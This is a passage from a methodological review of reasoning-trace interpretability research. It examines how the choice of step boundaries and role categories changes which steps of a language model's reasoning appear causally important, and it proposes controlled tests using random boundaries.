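The test with fixed windows provides no evidence about jumps, although Gwak and colleagues conclude that the patterns are robust. In all nine cases, the traces with the most jumps and the traces with the fewest had the same accuracy. These ties probably result from the definition of a jump, which is a change more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. If a trace has ten or fewer changes, none of them can be that far from the average, so a trace needs at least 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens, to contain a jump. If all five traces for a problem are shorter than that, they all have zero jumps and the score can't distinguish them.

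The cue-word test gives reasonable support for the pattern with jumps but little for the pattern with variance. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, high-variance traces scored 52% and low-variance traces 33% when steps were split at blank lines, but 27% and 43% when they were split at cue words. The repeated tests used one random seed and 30 problems per competition, so several of the smaller differences amount to only one or two problems. The blank-line results are averages over three seeds.

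Both scores describe a whole trace, so even if they were stable under every way of dividing the trace into steps, the steps with the most influence on the answer could still change.

### Attribution

*Tokengeist* (2026) varied the unit of attribution and found that sentences worked better with average attention, while words worked better with AttnTrace, another attention-based method. It used conversations involving AI agents, so the same units may not be best for long reasoning traces.

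No published study appears to have kept the reasoning traces and the attribution method fixed, changed only the step boundaries, and compared which passages came out as important. The closest is *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, which used a longer list of cue phrases to make finer segments. But it compared the models trained on the selected segments, not the passages that each segmentation ranked highest.

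### A test that changes only the boundaries

Such a test could start with finished traces and rollouts from every sentence. If researchers scored every segmentation from these rollouts, the scores would differ only because of the boundaries. Windows or clauses that end mid-sentence would need extra rollouts.

The test should compare each kind of step (paragraphs, cue-phrase segments and segments chosen by a language model) with random steps of the same lengths. Without this control, researchers couldn't tell whether the meaning of a boundary mattered or only the size of the steps. They could make the random steps by shuffling the lengths of the real ones. The paragraphs of the invented trace have one, two and four sentences, and these lengths can be arranged in six orders. Two of the five orders other than the real one put a boundary between the wrong answer in sentence (2) and the objection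 in sentence (3).

Random boundaries should also be spread through the trace like the real ones. A model might, for example, write many short paragraphs near the end, where the answer is already settled and few steps can change it. In a long trace, researchers could shuffle step lengths only within each tenth of the text. Every random boundary should fall at the end of a sentence, since otherwise the real boundaries might look better only because they don't split words or equations. Researchers could generate 100 random versions of each trace to see how much the results vary when the boundaries are unrelated to the meaning.

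Steps from two segmentations don't correspond one to one, so the comparison needs a common unit, such as tokens. Researchers could select the highest-scoring steps under each segmentation until these cover about 10% of the tokens, then measure what fraction of the selected tokens is the same. Two unrelated selections would share about 10% of their tokens by chance.

They could also measure how much the effects of sentences cancel out within a step, by applying the formula for direction consistency to success rates:

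cancellation ratio = |change in success rate across the step| / Σ |change across each sentence|

The hypothetical success rates used earlier for paragraph 2 of the invented trace give a ratio of 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, so the changes almost cancel. If paragraph breaks tend to separate helpful passages from harmful ones, real paragraphs should have higher ratios than random steps of the same length.

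Some disagreement between segmentations would come from sampling noise. To estimate how much, researchers could split the rollouts from each sentence in half and compare the passages selected from each half under the same segmentation. They could then compare the passages selected from the first half under one segmentation with those selected from the second half under another. The boundaries would matter only if the passages overlapped clearly less in the second comparison.

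If the test also compares step roles, people or a language model should label the sentences once, before anyone combines them into larger steps. Otherwise a role's average importance could change because the labels changed rather than because the step boundaries did. Researchers could measure the effect of relabelling separately.

They should also report how many traces each rule excludes and compare the rules on traces that all of them can divide. Like Cochran, they should register the rules in advance, and they should include enough incorrect traces to compare with correct ones. The 100 rollouts from every sentence of 20 traces in Bogdan and colleagues' design would be enough for a first version of the main comparison, without new sampling.

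## How the choice of categories changes which kinds of step look important

To compare kinds of step, researchers usually average the importance scores of all steps with the same role. When Bogdan and colleagues did this for their eight roles, calculations ranked highest by one measure, and plans and expressions of doubt by another. The choice of labels can also change the ranking, even if the traces and scores stay the same.

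### Rankings under different measures

The 20 traces come from ten problems in the MATH dataset, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved 25% to 75% of the time. They analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on an answer.

Active computation ranked highest by forced-answer importance, which compares the model's answers when it is interrupted just before and just after a sentence. But plan generation and uncertainty management both ranked above active computation and fact retrieval by counterfactual importance, which compares complete rollouts.

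In the 66666 trace, for example, rollouts are much more likely to reach 19 bits once the model has proposed the decimal conversion in sentence 13. The calculation that produces 19 in sentence 41 may therefore have little counterfactual importance, because the model would probably have reached 19 anyway. But if the model has to answer just before sentence 41, it can't write out the rest of the calculation, so its forced answers are likely to change once the result is in the text.

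The categories rank differently by attention than by counterfactual importance. The receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, attended most to plan generation, uncertainty management and self checking, and very little to active computation. Yet self checking ranks low by counterfactual importance.

A check can affect the text that follows it without changing the answer. Late in a trace about how many more 4's than 8's appear in a book's page numbers, the model proposed checking the hundreds place for 4's again. That proposal raised the chance of a later sentence like "Correct. And for the tens place..." by 0.43. But the model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, and the final answer was still wrong.

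Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and the attention analysis with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Planning and uncertainty management again had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval. This is only a partial replication, because they used the same ten problems, both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and they did not repeat the attention masking.

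Noise is unlikely to explain why plans scored higher than calculations. When the model resampled a calculation, it usually wrote something similar, so fewer rollouts passed the filter that required a different meaning. Noise inflates a KL score more when fewer rollouts remain, so it should have raised the scores of calculations more than those of plans.

However, a high average for planning doesn't show that having a plan improves the answer. Counterfactual importance compares a sentence with whatever the model writes in its place, which may be another plan. One alternative to sentence 13 was a plan to convert the first few digits to binary, and it led to a wrong answer. Sentence 13 may be important because of what it proposes, which its role alone doesn't capture.

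### Position in the trace

Roles also differ in where they occur in a trace. Problem setup comes about 10% of the way through on average and has moderate to high counterfactual importance. Self-checking occurs mostly in the second half and scores lower. Final answer emission comes at about 90% and scores lowest.

Steps near the end of a trace often can't change the answer as much as earlier ones. If the model succeeds in 50% of rollouts, its next step can change that rate by at most 50 percentage points, averaged over all the steps it might write. If it already succeeds in 95%, the limit is 9.5 points. A role that usually appears late could therefore score low even if its steps had the largest effect possible at that stage.

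Bogdan and colleagues plot each role's mean importance against its mean position, which shows the problem but doesn't correct for it. Leaving out sentences that come after the rollouts agree removes only the most extreme cases. A fairer comparison would match sentences that have different roles but start from similar distributions of answers.

A sentence's position affects its attention score in two opposite ways. A late sentence shares attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer to the text that follows, which raises it. Bogdan and colleagues excluded pairs of sentences that were very close together but did not otherwise adjust for position. In exploratory analyses, they found no sign that position invalidated their results.

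The choice of problems matters for a similar reason. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B was likely to succeed from the first step onward in 61% of responses with thinking mode on, and in 24% with it off. A ranking of roles based on problems that a model solves about half the time may not hold for problems where the answer is nearly settled before the trace begins.

### Merging and splitting categories

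Suppose ten uncertainty steps have a mean importance of 0.10, ten checking steps have a mean of 0.02, and planning steps have a mean of 0.08. Uncertainty then ranks first. If a different taxonomy puts uncertainty and checking in one category, their combined mean is 0.06 and planning ranks first.

Splitting a category can have an equally large effect. Suppose two of the ten uncertainty steps abandon an approach and score 0.42 each, while the other eight only express confusion and score 0.02 each.

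| Categories | First | Second | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, planning and checking | uncertainty, 0.10 | planning, 0.08 | checking, 0.02 |
| Uncertainty and checking merged | planning, 0.08 | merged category, 0.06 | none |
| Uncertainty split in two | backtracking, 0.42 | planning, 0.08 | confusion and checking, both 0.02 |

The main claim in *Thought Anchors* is that the most influential sentences are typically planning or backtracking. But backtracking is grouped under uncertainty management, and the score is an average for that whole category, so it can't show how much of the importance comes from backtracking.

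A category's total importance also depends on how many sentences it contains. Active computation makes up 32.7% of the sentences and plan generation 15.5%, so computation would matter more in total unless its mean importance per sentence was less than about 47% of that for plan generation. Calculations can therefore matter more as a group even if a typical plan matters more than a typical calculation.

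In the 66666 trace, different labels could change the role assigned to the most important sentence. Sentence 12 proposes making sure of the first answer, sentence 13 suggests working out the decimal value, and sentence 14 says that this will "cross-verify" the result. GPT-4o labelled sentence 12 uncertainty management and sentences 13 and 14 plan generation. Someone who labels whole passages could reasonably call all three verification, which would make the most important sentence part of a check.

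The label "self checking" also covers only part of the checking in this trace. The model checks its earlier work from sentence 46 to sentence 63, but only sentence 46, "Wait, let me check my calculations again", has the label. Ten of the other 17 sentences are labeled "active computation". The definition of self checking includes checking calculations, so GPT-4o could have labeled these ten "self checking" instead. The low importance of self checking may therefore be weak evidence about the importance of the calculations that carry out the checks.

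### Sentences with more than one label

GPT-4o could give a sentence several labels, but Bogdan and colleagues don't say how they chose one for the analysis. The choice hardly matters if GPT-4o almost always returned one label, but the definitions can overlap. The labelling instructions put "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, so sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate", fits both that label and plan generation.

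If the most important sentences had two labels, they could greatly affect the average importance of each category. Suppose eight sentences have only a planning label and a mean importance of 0.04, eight have only an uncertainty label and a mean of 0.05, and two have both labels and an importance of 0.30 each.

| Treatment of the two sentences with both labels | Planning | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
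| Count them as planning | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| Count them as uncertainty | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Count them in both categories | 0.092 | 0.100 |

Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting how many sentences received several labels and repeating the ranking under each rule.

### Similar roles applied to paragraphs

Du and colleagues used similar roles but had GPT-5.4-mini label paragraphs. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 0.1, and measured the share of consequential steps in each role. The table shows the roles that stood out in Qwen3-1.7B's responses to two years of AIME problems and to GSM8K.

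| Mode | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | uncertainty management and self checking | final answer emission |
| With thinking | active computation and uncertainty management | final answer emission |

Uncertainty management also ranks high here, but planning doesn't. This may be because a paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows it, so giving the paragraph a single label may attribute the plan's effect to the calculation. The two studies also used different models and measures, so their results can't show whether the larger steps caused the difference.

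Separating correct from incorrect responses matters. Final answer emission scored lowest in *Thought Anchors* but leads among the incorrect responses here. Du and colleagues suggest that the non-thinking model often invents a wrong answer at the very end. The *Thought Anchors* result also rests on few sentences, because final answers make up only 0.7% of its dataset.

Rankings were largely stable on the harder datasets across three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with thinking turned off. GSM8K was the main exception.

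### Judging importance from the text

If important steps had recognisable wording, a language model could find them by reading the trace, without any rollouts. Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models to rate how much each step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. They also finetuned versions of the same models, called critics, on rollout results to predict the success rate after each step.

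Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge could be right about 98% of the time by calling every step unimportant. The researchers therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a ranking puts consequential steps near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02.

Even perfect estimates of the true effects wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers scored steps with half of the rollouts and tested the scores against labels from the other half. The table gives the ranges for responses from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking.

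| Ranking | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Finetuned critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best judge without finetuning beat random ranking, but it scored only a ninth of the noise ceiling on problems from the datasets used to train the critics and a sixth on a new dataset. The critics did much better on incorrect responses than on correct ones. For incorrect responses to problems from the familiar datasets, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of 61% to 62%. For correct responses, only 8% to 16% were, compared with a ceiling of 72%.

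The critics may have done well on incorrect responses partly because the consequential steps there are often the ones that state the final answer, which are easy to recognise. In correct responses, the most interesting steps are those where the model discovers how to solve the problem, and the critics mostly missed them.

Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about importance. But the critics also had to estimate how likely another model was to succeed before and after a step, which requires knowledge of that model as well as of the mathematics. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model evaluating a logical expression reaches the right answer from every point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary but has no measured effect, because the model would have worked that part out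 anyway. A critic that rated the step important because the logic requires it would therefore misjudge its score.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related task, identifying which steps in a trace causally influence later ones, and concluded that people misread how the steps influence one another.

### Removing steps by activations or by reading

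*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* defines a step's importance by whether it can be removed. The researchers first cut each trace down to an opening part that was enough for a correct answer. They then tried removing steps one at a time, leaving a step out only if the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five forced attempts and still assigned the remaining text a reasonably high probability.

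They compared three ways of deciding which steps to remove first. The first used gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's predictions for later steps are to each earlier step. The second used Gemini-2.5-Pro's judgment of the text, and the third chose steps at random. The table shows how much of the opening part was left, averaged over five models.

| Order of removal | Steps left, HARP problems | Steps left, MATH-500 problems |
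|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Random | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Gemini's judgment | 38.0% | 36.9% |

Using gradients to choose which steps to remove left fewer steps than using Gemini's judgment in all ten combinations of model and dataset. But gradients beat random removal in only nine, and by a few percentage points, so most of the reduction came from the search itself. Gemini's ranking did worse than random removal in all ten, whereas a ranking that contained no information should have done about as well.

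The researchers also trained probes to recognise important steps from the model's activations. The probes were right at least 80% of the time and Gemini at most 60%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The comparison favours the probes because the labels came from the gradient method, which uses the same model's internals, and because only the probes had training examples. Classifiers trained only on the wording of single steps did moderately well, so some of the gap may come from training rather than access to activations.

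The importance signal that the probe found in the activations correlated only weakly with a step's category, position or length. By this definition of importance, knowing that a step is a plan or a calculation is little help in predicting whether the model could do without it.

### Annotated links and attention masking

Lee and colleagues tested whether the connections that readers see between steps match causal effects inside a model. They scored pairs of steps with the attention-masking method from *Thought Anchors* and checked whether the highest-scoring pairs were linked in ReasoningFlow.

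For both QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on both AIME and GPQA, the masking scores were no better at finding links than choosing the nearest earlier steps. The scores beat random choice for QwQ-32B on AIME, but Lee and colleagues attribute this to distance, since links and large masking effects are both more common between neighbouring steps.

The result could mean that the links don't capture everything the model depends on. For example, a model may rely heavily on an earlier line for its notation or phrasing, even if no reader would call that line a premise. When the researchers inspected 30 pairs with extremely high masking scores but no link, they attributed seven to annotation errors. In the other 23, the steps were either unconnected or connected only through other steps. Annotation errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the strongest mismatches, but the check did not cover links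 with low masking scores.

The masking measure could also be the problem. Like deleting a step, blocking attention to one copy of a result leaves any other copy available. In the 66666 trace, sentence 32 calculates 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats it. Sentence 39 compares that number with powers of two, so it depends on the calculation, but the model could read the number from sentence 33 if sentence 32 were blocked. Masking also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training. Masking scores agree only weakly with effects measured by resampling, so they are a poor proxy for causal influence in general.

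The evidence shows that these masking scores and these links have little in common beyond distance. This is a narrower conclusion than Lee and colleagues' claim that causal dependencies do not reflect the structure of the text. Comparing linked and unlinked pairs that are equally far apart would show whether any other relationship remains. Repeating the test with resampling effects would show how much of the mismatch comes from masking.

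### Roles associated with correct answers

A role can be common in correct traces without having caused the correct answers. In ThinkARM, Li, Fan and colleagues found that after exploration, models more often monitored their progress or analysed the problem again in correct solutions, and more often carried on with execution or stopped early in incorrect ones. They call exploration a "critical branching point", but a comparison of finished traces can't show that more monitoring after exploration would produce more correct answers. A model might continue to execution because it has already misunderstood the problem.

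Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured such associations for nine behaviours in 15,282 traces. They define a behaviour's lift as

lift = share correct when the behaviour is present − share correct when it is absent

They state that lift is not a causal estimate. This matters most for doubt, which tends to appear on difficult problems. In the invented example below, traces with doubt are correct ten percentage points more often than traces without it on both hard and easy problems, yet doubt has a negative lift overall.

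| Problems | Traces with doubt | Correct | Traces without doubt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 50% | 20 | 40% |
| Easy | 10 | 90% | 90 | 80% |
| All | 90 | 54% | 110 | 73% |

To control for question difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues also generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 questions with the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B, then compared traces for the same question. The table gives accuracy differences in percentage points. The first column pools eight language models on three benchmarks.

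| Behaviour | All questions together | Same question, thinking | Same question, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

When the thinking model's attempts at the same question were compared, acknowledging uncertainty made almost no difference, so its negative lift may mostly come from being more common on harder questions. Self-correction had a stronger association within questions than in the pooled data. These comparisons still don't establish causes, because a bad start on one attempt can lead to both more doubt and a wrong answer.

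The result for well-matched confidence needs more caution. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours after seeing the correct answer, and traces with this label were correct 99.6% of the time. An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the reasoning weak and the confidence unjustified. GPT-4o didn't base the label on correctness alone, since it gave the label to only 3.4% of the language models' lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

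Doubt can have a large causal effect but only a weak association with success. The KL scores in *Thought Anchors* ignore the direction of an effect, so uncertainty management could rank high because its sentences have large effects, some toward the right answer and some away from it. A signed score would distinguish the sentences that help from those that hurt.

Researchers could also use existing rollouts to test how a sentence's role affects success. Rollouts that start from the same point share all the earlier text, and only random sampling determines the next sentence. Researchers could label that sentence in each rollout and compare success rates by role. If, after an exploration step, rollouts that continued with monitoring succeeded more often than those that continued with execution, the earlier text could not explain the difference. The content of the sentences still might, so researchers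 would need to repeat the comparison from many starting points to see whether the role had a consistent effect.
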